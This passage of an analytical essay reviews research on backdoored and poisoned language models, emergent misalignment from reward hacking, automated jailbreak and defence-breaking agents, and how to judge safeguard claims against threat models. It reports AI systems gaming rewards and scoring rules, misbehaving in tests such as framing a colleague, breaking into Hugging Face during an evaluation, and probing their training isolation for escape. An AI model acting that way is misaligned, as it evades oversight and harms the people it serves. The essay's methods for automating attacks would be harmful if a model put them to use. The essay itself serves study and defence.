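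Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They got similar results with a backdoor that switched an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. They also poisoned the later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to comply with such requests when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker would need access to a developer's fine-tuning data, perhaps by infiltrating a contractor, and the researchers note that nobody has studied closely how feasible that is.

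Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Earlier studies disagree about persistence, and none matches this case well. One found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived later training, but only tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, trained on comparatively little text. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted in large models, but it inserted them after the first stage. Souly and colleagues have therefore made it more plausible that an attacker could plant a simple backdoor, but how likely it is to survive later training is still unknown.

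### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

For deceptive alignment, a better experiment would let the behaviour arise from something developers already do. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) tries to reproduce an experiment of this kind that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They trained models on the company's own coding tasks, some of which allowed reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the work. For instance, a model could end a program before the tests ran so that it counted as a pass. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, though nobody had trained them to.

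The origin is less artificial than a researcher-chosen trigger, but it isn't wholly natural. The tasks were deliberately vulnerable, and the models learned about the available cheats either from the prompt or from invented documents added to their training data. Golechha and colleagues, who also work at UK AISI, consider this plausible because real descriptions of reward hacking could easily end up in a model's training data. They judge a model organism partly by whether its flaw arises in roughly the way a dangerous model's would, since a similar origin is some reason to expect similar internals. By that standard, *Sleeper Agents* is a fair model of poisoning but a poor model of deceptive alignment.

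Golechha and colleagues couldn't use Claude or Anthropic's training system, so they used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt included a description of the cheats and a request not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. When information about the cheats came only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

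Misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. In the experiments with documents alone, the worst model misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of cases on average across six tests. It misbehaved in 65 per cent of cases on one test, Frame Colleague, which accounted for about five-sixths of that average. A comparison model, trained in the same way but with no chance to cheat, also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole figure. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, three models became more misaligned and the largest became less so.

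These experiments therefore give some evidence that harmful behaviour can arise without anyone planting it, though not reliably and not in every model. They don't show that it would stay hidden until a trigger appeared, which is what made the planted backdoors hard to remove. Nobody has yet found a hidden behaviour that arose in ordinary training and then shown that it survives safety training.

### A planted flaw may be easier to find

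Critics usually treat the artificiality of planted backdoors as a reason to think the danger is exaggerated, but it can also make a defence look better than it is. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could detect when one of the sleeper agents was about to misbehave, before the model had written anything.

The researchers gave the model a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "no" or "yes", and recorded its internal state in each case. If h(x) is the list of numbers that describes the model's state after it reads the text x, they computed

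d = h(question answered "no") − h(question answered "yes")

and gave any new prompt x the score h(x) · d, which is high when the model's state points in the same direction as d. The probe used no information about the trigger or the insecure code. Yet its AUROC was 99.3 per cent, which means that a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor had a 99.3 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Similar probes worked on every sleeper agent they tried, and found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

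The researchers were suspicious that detection had worked so easily. When they replaced d with random directions, most made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 per cent. They found that the difference between safe and triggering prompts was one of the most prominent features of the model's internal state when it read coding questions. They thought this might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoor. Training a model on many examples that differ mainly in one respect could well make that respect stand out. A model that became deceptive naturally might lack this signal, and Anthropic says its research reveals little about what such a model would look like.

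Hubinger similarly trusts the sleeper agents more for testing whether training changes behaviour than for testing methods that look inside a model, because those methods depend more on exactly how the behaviour got there. He may be right that the first use is safer, but both depend to some extent on how the flaw arose.

The probe's success is encouraging for detecting poisoned models, since a real poisoner would also have to train in a trigger, though perhaps with far fewer examples. It is weak evidence that a probe would detect a naturally deceptive model, because the planted version was probably an easy case. The failure of safety training is harder to interpret, since nobody knows whether planted behaviour is easier to remove than natural behaviour. It refutes the claim that ordinary safety training would remove any hidden behaviour, just as tampering can refute a claim about unlearning,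 but it gives no reason to think that a particular model on the market is hiding one.

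## Whether more capable AI will make strong attacks cheap

Developers may keep a safeguard in use for years, so an attacker who is rare when they test it may be common before they retire it. Critics who call an attacker unrealistic are judging by how few people have the necessary access or skill today. Skill is the advantage most likely to spread. Boundary Point Jailbreaking cost only $330 in queries against Anthropic's classifiers, but its inventors had spent months developing it. If an AI system could do that work, many more people could carry out the attack.

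The argument from future capability runs as follows:

1. Many of the strongest attacks are rare because few people are able to design them.
2. AI systems can do a growing share of the design work, and almost anyone can rent or download one.
3. Some of today's safeguards will still be in use when that share is much larger.
4. Developers should therefore already test against attackers who would be unrealistic today.

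The argument is about skill, which is only part of what an attack costs. Roughly, the cost is

(hours of skilled work × wage) + computing + queries + replacement accounts.

AI mainly reduces the effort of inventing an attack. An agent that had invented Boundary Point Jailbreaking without human help would still have needed new accounts as the provider closed the flagged ones.

A separate worry is that a model might work against its own safeguards. No human attacker would be involved, so questions about a person's budget or skill would hardly apply. The evidence here is about AI used as a tool by people who choose the target and want the result.

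### When attackers and targets both improve

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how the success of a jailbreak depends on the abilities of the attacking model and its target. They used four published methods in which one model writes jailbreaks for another in ordinary language, without access to the target's weights. For attackers, they used open models fine-tuned on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they wouldn't refuse the task. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

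They tested more than 600 pairs on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, as a rough measure of its ability. Models with higher scores were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets.

For an attacker with score a and a target with score t, they modelled the success rate p as

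logit(p) = k × [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give these predictions:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1% |

In the top half of the table, attackers improve while the target stays the same, and the bottom half shows the reverse. If both improve and the gap between them stays constant, the formula predicts no change. The study therefore supports either side of the argument, depending on whether the target or the attackers are assumed to stay the same.

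Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They represent a person by an exam score of 0.898, but nobody knows what score corresponds to a person's skill at jailbreaking. The forecast also covers only people working unaided, and someone who can direct a capable model may become a better attacker as models improve.

The formula is least certain for the best-protected models. Four early Llama models (three Llama 2 and one Llama 3) were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training, so the researchers left them out of the median. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family predicted the results for leading closed models well, but all of those models outscored every attacker in the study. Any prediction about how they would hold up against an attacker stronger than themselves is therefore an extrapolation.

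Exam scores may also fail to measure specialised skill. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey first released in 2024, describes models with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger ones after being trained to do so. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make their predictions wrong, though they cite evidence that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer ones.

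### Models that persuade other models

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested how little a person needs to contribute to a jailbreak. They gave four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, a written instruction to jailbreak another model, then left them to hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets. The attackers were existing models with no special training. Three models, two of them also targets, rated the targets' answers to 70 harmful requests from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

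The best-known result is a 97.14 per cent success rate, which the survey repeats as an overall figure. This is the share of requests (68 of 70) that drew a top-rated answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not an attacker's chance of success against any particular model. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-rated answer to at least one of the four attackers on only 2.86 per cent of the requests, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-4o and 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

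The attacking models differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got top-rated answers from at least one target on 90 per cent of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 13 per cent. Qwen3's messages often included an explanation of its plan to the target, and it sometimes stopped acting as the attacker and worked to prevent the jailbreak.

When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-rated answer only about 4 per cent of the time. The conversations clearly made a difference, but the study did not compare them with similar conversations held by people. It is therefore better evidence that AI can replace a patient human than that it can outperform one, though replacement may be enough for the argument about cost.

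Newer models are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacking model worked for days without a human expert and found failures in every category of harm. At least four of five judging models agreed on each failure. However, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most of the attacks. Scattered failures are also much easier to find than a universal jailbreak, so the result doesn't conflict with FAR.AI's finding no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

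### Agents that attack published defences

Some attacks require programming as well as persuasion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work that Athalye and colleagues had done by hand in 2018. It contains 51 working implementations of image-classifier defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a fixed limit. The agent succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

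The newest published scores seem to be those in the July 2025 conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025):

| Agent | Research defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

In the first version, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. A researcher could try each of the 75 defences once for less than $300. The low cost matters even when most attempts fail, because an attacker can choose whichever defence breaks.

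Many of the agents' attacks failed for reasons that had little to do with the strength of the defence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, found usable gradients for 22, and broke 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions it didn't have. Better programming alone would probably raise the scores, and models have improved a great deal at programming since mid-2025. But these defences protect image classifiers whose code the agent can read, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about whether agents could break a hosted chatbot's safeguards.

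Automated attacks on defences against prompt injection have had mixed results. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its attack raised the success rate against the filter PIGuard from 6.6 to 14.8 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, and against another filter, ProtectAI, from 8.2 to 19.1 per cent. The attack had little effect on two other defences, Progent and ROPE. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defence, tried AutoDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but left it out of the main tests because it barely improved on the original attacks.

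A poor result from one automated attacker is weak evidence that a defence is good, though. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, a different attack succeeded against PIGuard in 71 per cent of cases. The models and tasks differed, so the figures don't show which attack is stronger, but a designer who ran only the weaker one could easily be falsely reassured.

### Agents that design new attacks

*Claudini* (2026) comes closest to testing whether AI can do the work of human experts. The researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 white-box attacks with their results and asked it to design a better one. The agent wrote a new method, ran it, studied the result and tried again, up to about 100 times. The researchers used a fixed computing budget to keep comparisons fair.

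One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that companies can use as a filter. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing attack succeeded on 47.5 per cent of the requests, while the agent's best methods from two independent runs succeeded on 75 and 80 per cent. Each attack used 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about 50 minutes on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ a second.

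The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The agent developed its attack methods on smaller, unrelated models, using a task that had nothing to do with harmful requests. Its best method then succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded in 82 per cent after automatic tuning. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, also designed a method that succeeded every time. Attackers could therefore do this kind of work without relying on a commercial provider that might refuse their requests or ban them.

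The agents mostly combined and adjusted existing ideas. When Opus 4.6 started with only one attack and internet access, its best result on the practice task was far worse than with the full library. People had invented the methods in that library, and the researchers supervised the agents. One agent began exploiting the scoring rules late in its run, and another found a shortcut that the researchers had to forbid.

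This still supports the argument that more capable AI will make strong attacks easier to carry out, because someone with a public library of attacks and a capable agent may not need to invent anything. But the attacks require the target's gradients, so the researchers see limited potential for serious misuse. The size of the improvement also depends on the details of the test. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues reported success rates against the OpenAI filter of up to 40 per cent for the new attacks and at most 10 per cent for the old ones.

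*AutoRISE* (2026) reports that an agent did better when it could rewrite the whole attack program than when it could only choose from a library or adjust settings. This comparison used only GPT-4.1 as the target, so it doesn't show whether the advantage grows or shrinks against stronger models. The agent's strategies also worked across five model families.

### What cyberattack tests suggest

Hacking also used to depend on scarce experts, and AI has improved at it much faster than in the published attacks on AI defences. Before April 2025, no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, in runs of up to 50 million tokens. A newer version has since completed all of AISI's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack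 simulations*.

These tests are indirect evidence that attacks on safeguards could become much cheaper, because they show how quickly AI can take over difficult technical work. But hacking and jailbreaking are different skills. A program can check whether a hacker has found the hidden flag, whereas someone seeking help with a biological weapon may have no way to tell whether the answer is right. Software also tends to respond to an attack the same way each time, while a language model may not. Carlini and colleagues add that models can learn from thousands of online tutorials on hacking software, but from far fewer on attacking AI defences.

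Persuading a model may require different abilities. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated more strongly with their exam scores in social science than in science and technology, though they don't claim a causal link. The cyber results are probably a better guide to work like *Claudini*'s, in which an agent writes code and receives a score after every attempt.

Capture-the-flag scores can also exaggerate practical skill, since an agent that does well on exercises may still fail on messy real code. They can understate progress too. On *AutoAdvExBench*, Opus 4 did only slightly better than Sonnet 3.5 on the course exercises but broke more than twice as many of the research defences.

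### Why defenders may keep up

Defenders can use the same agents, and *Claudini* recommends that they treat attacks by research agents as the minimum test for any new defence. A developer has full access to its own system and needn't worry about being banned. It may also have stronger models than its attackers. For example, Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos to roughly 50 organisations. But the developer must find and fix many weaknesses, while an attacker may need only one.

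Better defences can also come to require less computation. Cunningham and colleagues cut the computation needed for Anthropic's classifiers to a fortieth of what an earlier design used, while refusing only 0.05 per cent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested. These are the company's own results, and hours of testing may be a poor guide to what an automated attacker could do by running continuously.

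A provider can also replace a hosted safeguard when somebody breaks it. *Adversarial Tales*, an account by the security company F5, describes how Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, after 18 days of US government controls prompted by a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had added a classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of tests. The classifier also flagged some legitimate programming requests, so this kind of repair hinders honest users too.

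The third step of the argument is therefore doubtful for hosted services. By the time cheap agents can break today's safeguard, the provider may have replaced it, and the model behind it may be harder to fool. But a better model doesn't automatically improve a separate classifier, so the provider has to keep upgrading both. An old model that its company no longer maintains would be much like the unchanged target in the table of predictions.

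### Weights that nobody can recall

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because any future attacker can try to break the safeguards in weights that have already been downloaded. The developer can publish a better version but can't make people use it. Attackers can also use methods like *Claudini*'s directly.

More capable AI adds little to the threat against most current safeguards on open models, because people can already remove them cheaply. It matters more for the few safeguards that still resist attack. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted a modest fine-tuning attack, but a future agent might gather suitable text and run a much larger attack for someone who couldn't do it without help. A developer who publishes weights because such an attack is too difficult today is assuming that it will remain so.

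More capable AI may also give attackers less reason to break old models. An agent that knows enough biology to write the missing training material could answer the attacker's questions directly. Newer open models may also be more useful to the attacker than an old one with its safeguards removed. Breaking an old model therefore adds to the danger mainly if that model can still do something that easier alternatives can't.

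Cheap attacks on open models can also affect hosted services. If a company uses GPT-OSS-Safeguard as its filter, attackers can study the same model on their own machines. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retest existing systems whenever somebody releases a substantially stronger open model, since it may also be better at attacking them.

### The cost that would settle the question

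The most useful evidence would be the cost of breaking the best current safeguard, measured again with each new generation of attacking models. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a starting point. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), divides the money spent on a model in one domain by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Many of these may be minor variants of one another, so FAR.AI also estimates what it would cost an attacker to find just one.

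FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models it tested, so it can give only a lower bound for them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that human expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some other models. If a new attacking model produced the same increase without an expert, that would be direct evidence for the second step of the argument.

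Finding out whether more capable AI makes strong attacks easier would take two series of measurements, and nobody seems to have published either. In the first, testers would keep an exact copy of today's best safeguard and attack it with each new model. In the second, they would use each new model to attack the best safeguard at the time. Both would have to count human hours, computing, queries and closed accounts, because a fall in one could hide a rise in another.

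If the cost of an attack fell for the preserved safeguard but not for the latest one, attackers would be improving while hosted services kept pace. Developers would then have more reason to worry about released weights and neglected services than about services they keep up to date. If the cost fell for both, an attack that only a few specialists can manage today would be a realistic threat to hosted services too. If it fell for neither, cheap expert effort would have made less difference than the argument implies.

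## Matching the attacker to what the safeguard is claimed to do

Critics judge a demonstration by how closely its attacker resembles real ones, while defenders of strong tests care about how much the attack reveals. Many disputes become easier to resolve if a demonstration counts against a claim whenever the attacker falls within the threat model that the claim states or reasonably implies. This extends Carlini and colleagues' rule about stated threat models to implied ones. Whether an attacker is too strong then depends on the claim, so the same attack can refute one claim about a safeguard and be irrelevant to another.

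In 2018, Athalye and colleagues matched their attacks to what each defence's designers claimed. They left out one defence from the same conference as those they tested because its designers claimed only black-box security. They also noted that it is often easy to fool a classifier by ignoring the agreed limits on the attacker, but doing so would not have shown that the designers' claims were wrong.

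Many claims don't mention an attacker, so readers have to infer one from the circumstances. A company that publishes a model's weights and calls the model safe to release implies that it is safe even if people fine-tune it. A company that says its customers can't get help with nerve agents implies that this holds for patient customers with several accounts, but probably not for people who steal the model. A company that calls its model "robust" without saying against whom has left the matter open, so readers can fairly assume a strong attacker.

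### From a demonstration to a verdict

The rule can be applied in five steps:

1. State the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false, using the words its makers used before the attack.
2. List the actors it covers.
3. Compare their access, knowledge and budget with those of the attacker in the demonstration.
4. Ask what harmful help the attacker obtained.
5. Say which claim the result refutes, and which related claims it leaves standing.

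The third step needs care because a claim about customers doesn't cover an expert who uses the model's weights to find a prompt, but it does cover a customer who copies that prompt. The fourth step matters because the outputs counted in a high success rate may be rude jokes or wrong answers.

Here are the steps applied to four kinds of safeguard, using attacks already described:

| Safeguard | Claim | Actors the claim covers | Attacker in the demonstration | Help obtained | Verdict |
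|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter on a hosted model | Novices can't get detailed help with biological weapons | Unskilled customers whose accounts the provider can ban | Experts sending hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts exempt from bans | Much of the expected technical detail | Refutes "no black-box attack works", but not the claim about novices |
| Unlearning in a hosted model | (a) Customers can't extract the knowledge; (b) the knowledge is gone | (a) Customers; (b) anyone, because the claim is about the weights | Researchers who retrain the model on a few unrelated examples | Correct multiple-choice answers | Refutes (b), but not (a) |
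| Tamper-resistant training of an open model | The safeguard survives a stated amount of fine-tuning | Anyone who can download the model and pay for that much training | Researchers who repeat the designers' own attacks | Scores close to those of an undefended model | Refutes the claim |
| Backdoor removal by ordinary safety training | The training removes hidden behaviour, whoever put it there | Poisoners, insiders and suppliers who acted earlier | Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves | Insecure code when the trigger appears | Refutes the claim, but doesn't show that any model in use has a backdoor |

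Two of these verdicts could change without new research. If somebody published prompts that get past the filter, novices could copy them, and the first claim would fail until the provider patched the filter. One attack on an unlearned model produced text that a customer could type, so claim (a) holds only while customers don't have such text.

In the last row, critics can't object that the researchers planted the flaw, because the claim covers flaws that somebody planted.

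### Sabre and the attacks its designers called out of scope

The rule works only if people can agree on what a claim covered, and designers sometimes explain this after an attack. Sabre is a defence that processes each image before it reaches an image classifier. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, presented it at a leading security conference in 2024 and claimed that it was three times as robust as the best existing defence, cutting the success rate of the strongest attacks on a standard set of small photographs from 29 to 11 per cent.

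Carlini (2024) reported in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that Sabre's apparent strength came from a bug in the designers' test code. After he fixed one line, accuracy under attack fell to zero. The designers changed the code three times in response, and he broke each new version with an equally small edit.

| Version of Sabre | What the designers had changed | Accuracy on the photographs under Carlini's attack |
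|---|---|---|
| First | (original code) | 0% |
| Second | Added a step that rounds pixel values | 0% |
| Third | Rounded the values in another part of the code | 0% |
| Fourth | Removed the rounding | 4% |

Carlini had to train the second model himself, because the designers had not yet released theirs. That version still gave some protection on images of handwritten digits, where his attack succeeded 21 per cent of the time. But a 2017 paper had reported a success rate of only 13 per cent against rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to weaken the protection.

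Carlini sent Sabre's designers an early copy of his criticisms of their testing and printed their reply in full. They said that designing attacks specifically for Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. They had used "adaptive attacks" to mean choosing the most suitable of several existing attacks for each image. They also said that their threat model covered only white-box attacks that use gradients, which excluded gradient-free attacks and attacks that add random noise.

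He answered that "adaptive attack" already had a standard meaning, that the paper never stated that the designers were using a different one, and that the paper described Sabre as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. He wrote that if resisting a fixed list of old attacks were enough, hundreds of papers would already have succeeded. He also argued that a white-box threat model includes attackers who don't use gradients, because anyone who can compute them can choose to ignore them.

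Carlini seems clearly right on the last point. A threat model can limit what an attacker has, but an attacker who has the weights won't avoid a method because the designers didn't consider it. The original claim would have failed even with the designers' exclusions, because Carlini's first break used the gradient-based attack from their own tests, with the bug removed. He says they acknowledged that it reduced Sabre's accuracy to zero.

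They disagreed more deeply about what a test can establish. The paper reported about 93 per cent accuracy even when an attacker could change every pixel by half its range. That is enough to turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier could be that accurate against such an attacker. The designers accepted this theoretical argument but replied that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". Their reply would be reasonable if they had claimed only that certain attacks failed, but they had claimed robustness.

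Designers can always respond to a failure by narrowing their claim, and sometimes they should, because an honest narrow claim is more useful than a false broad one. But the attack still refuted the original claim. The designers of the tamper-resistant method in the table also reduced the number of training steps they said it could withstand. Readers can track such changes if designers publish a dated threat model before testing and keep it available after revising it.

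### Which attackers developers say they cover

After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve and note that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. If a framework doesn't specify which attackers its safeguards are meant to stop, a regulator will struggle to decide whether a successful attack shows that the company broke its promise.

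Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is fairly specific. The version that took effect in July recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe from progressively stronger attackers as the models become more capable:

| What the model can do | Attackers the argument should cover |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams, whether they use the product or steal the weights |
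| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, including teams with stolen or modified weights |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive |

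For the first row, the policy calls for precautions against opportunistic theft. For the other two, it suggests security at roughly RAND's SL4, the second-highest level.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. Its plan for the first row includes keeping classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers. It expects to meet the recommendation but offers no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting. For the second row, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. If a well-funded team with stolen weights carried out a successful attack, the recommended standard would not have been met, but Anthropic would not necessarily have broken a promise.

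Even this wording leaves room for argument. The researchers who beat Anthropic's classifiers could count as a "relatively small team", but they were much more skilled than the people with basic training described in the first row, and their accounts were exempt from bans. Whether their attack counts against the claim depends on whether "small team" includes experts and how much bans would have slowed them down.

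Anthropic has also previously narrowed the range of attackers a safeguard is meant to stop. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, activated in May 2025, is meant to protect the weights of its more dangerous models from theft. The standard already excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with similar resources. According to Anthropic's list of changes, a revision on 14 May 2025 also excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Previously, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

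This change differs from the Sabre case because the list doesn't mention an attack that prompted it, and anyone can compare the two versions. But it made the standard easier to meet. A later theft by a sophisticated insider acting alone might have refuted the earlier claim but would not have refuted the revised one.

OpenAI's position is less clear. The contents page of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model, and puts security controls under a third heading, which helps to separate different kinds of claim. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* nevertheless called for the company to say which threats and actors it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that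 OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026, so the 2025 text may no longer describe its plans.

Sometimes the attacker a safeguard is meant to stop is the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that teams of its strongest models now test the isolated systems in which it trains new ones by trying to escape. For instance, they try to reach the internet or contact other agents they should not be able to contact. This attacker is realistic, since OpenAI built the isolation to contain models like these. A future model might still be more capable than the ones that tested the isolation.

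### From hours of evasion to an estimate of risk

The five steps can show that a claim is false, but a company also has to decide whether a safeguard that can be broken with some effort is good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which summarises guidance the institute published in 2025, sets out a process for making that decision. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the threat actors and its assumptions. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

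The guidance covers safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful answers, those that keep dangerous people off the service, and those that maintain both over time. It doesn't cover protection against theft of the model, so a developer could follow all five steps correctly without learning what someone with stolen weights could do.

The AI Security Institute recommends using outside testers, or at least having outsiders check the developer's own evidence. It also sees value in publishing the final justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. Publication would make it harder for a company to change which attackers it says it had in mind.

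A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through one for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to cause a given harm from those based on measures that prevent misuse. Testers can check the first kind with every safeguard removed, but to check the second they need to attack the safeguards.

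Clymer and colleagues make the second kind of argument. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A serious attempt to cause large-scale harm takes the novice more than two weeks. The hypothetical service has refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks and bans. The developer also patches weaknesses every day and buys black-market jailbreaks that a novice could afford.

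A red team (people paid to attack the system) tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give, and records how long each tester takes to obtain successive answers. Constant bans would disrupt the work, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty instead. A second team estimates the right penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't use. This is one way to include the effect of losing accounts, which most jailbreak studies leave out.

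The red team is supposed to be somewhat better than the real attackers, with members who are more competent than novices on average and have at least as much money and information. In this method, the testers' extra skill shortens the estimated time needed to beat the safeguard, which should make the developer more cautious.

The developer then converts time into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

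Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer estimates this risk with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing people down. If someone makes Q requests a day with an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests. Then

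p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

With the safeguards, an attacker who persists eventually has the same chance of success, but reaches it later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 answers, makes five requests a day and would have to spend another 80 days evading safeguards. The work takes 20 days with the unguarded model and 100 with the guarded one. Suppose also that ten people a year make an attempt, and that those who finish the work have a 10 per cent chance of success while those who stop earlier have none. If 60 per cent would keep trying for 20 days but only 5 per cent for 100, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.6 a year to 0.05.

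This calculation depends heavily on how patient people are, and it assumes they keep making the same requests to the same model. Under that assumption, a very slow safeguard could make someone less likely to succeed than with no assistant, although in practice they would stop using it. Anthropic's records of misuse show people switching to a competitor's model in this situation. Clymer and colleagues say some of their assumptions are false, but developers can choose cautious versions of them.

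The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the link between test results and decisions as the main benefit. To interpret a result such as six hours of expert work, a developer needs to know how much evasion time corresponds to an acceptable risk. It can then decide in advance when it will strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

The estimate must also hold after release, when many more people can search for jailbreaks and share them. Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure in which everyone gets a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, because each novice still needs time to use the answers. A developer that promises to respond within one month would therefore have enough time. Both periods are illustrative, and the argument would fail for any harm that someone could cause within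 days or with only a few answers.

Clymer and colleagues base their case on the claim that the assistant can cause serious harm only by helping novices along one particular route. They don't try to cover experts who have stolen the weights, so a developer worried about them would need a separate argument.

### One safeguard and three kinds of attacker

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on who the attackers are. Suppose a hosted model attracts 1,000 opportunists, 50 persistent attackers and two people who have a copy of the model's weights. All the figures in this example are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

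| Attackers | Expected harm without a safeguard | Share blocked | Expected harm with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 opportunists | 1.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 50 persistent attackers | 0.5 | 40% | 0.30 |
| 2 weight holders | 0.2 | 0% | 0.20 |
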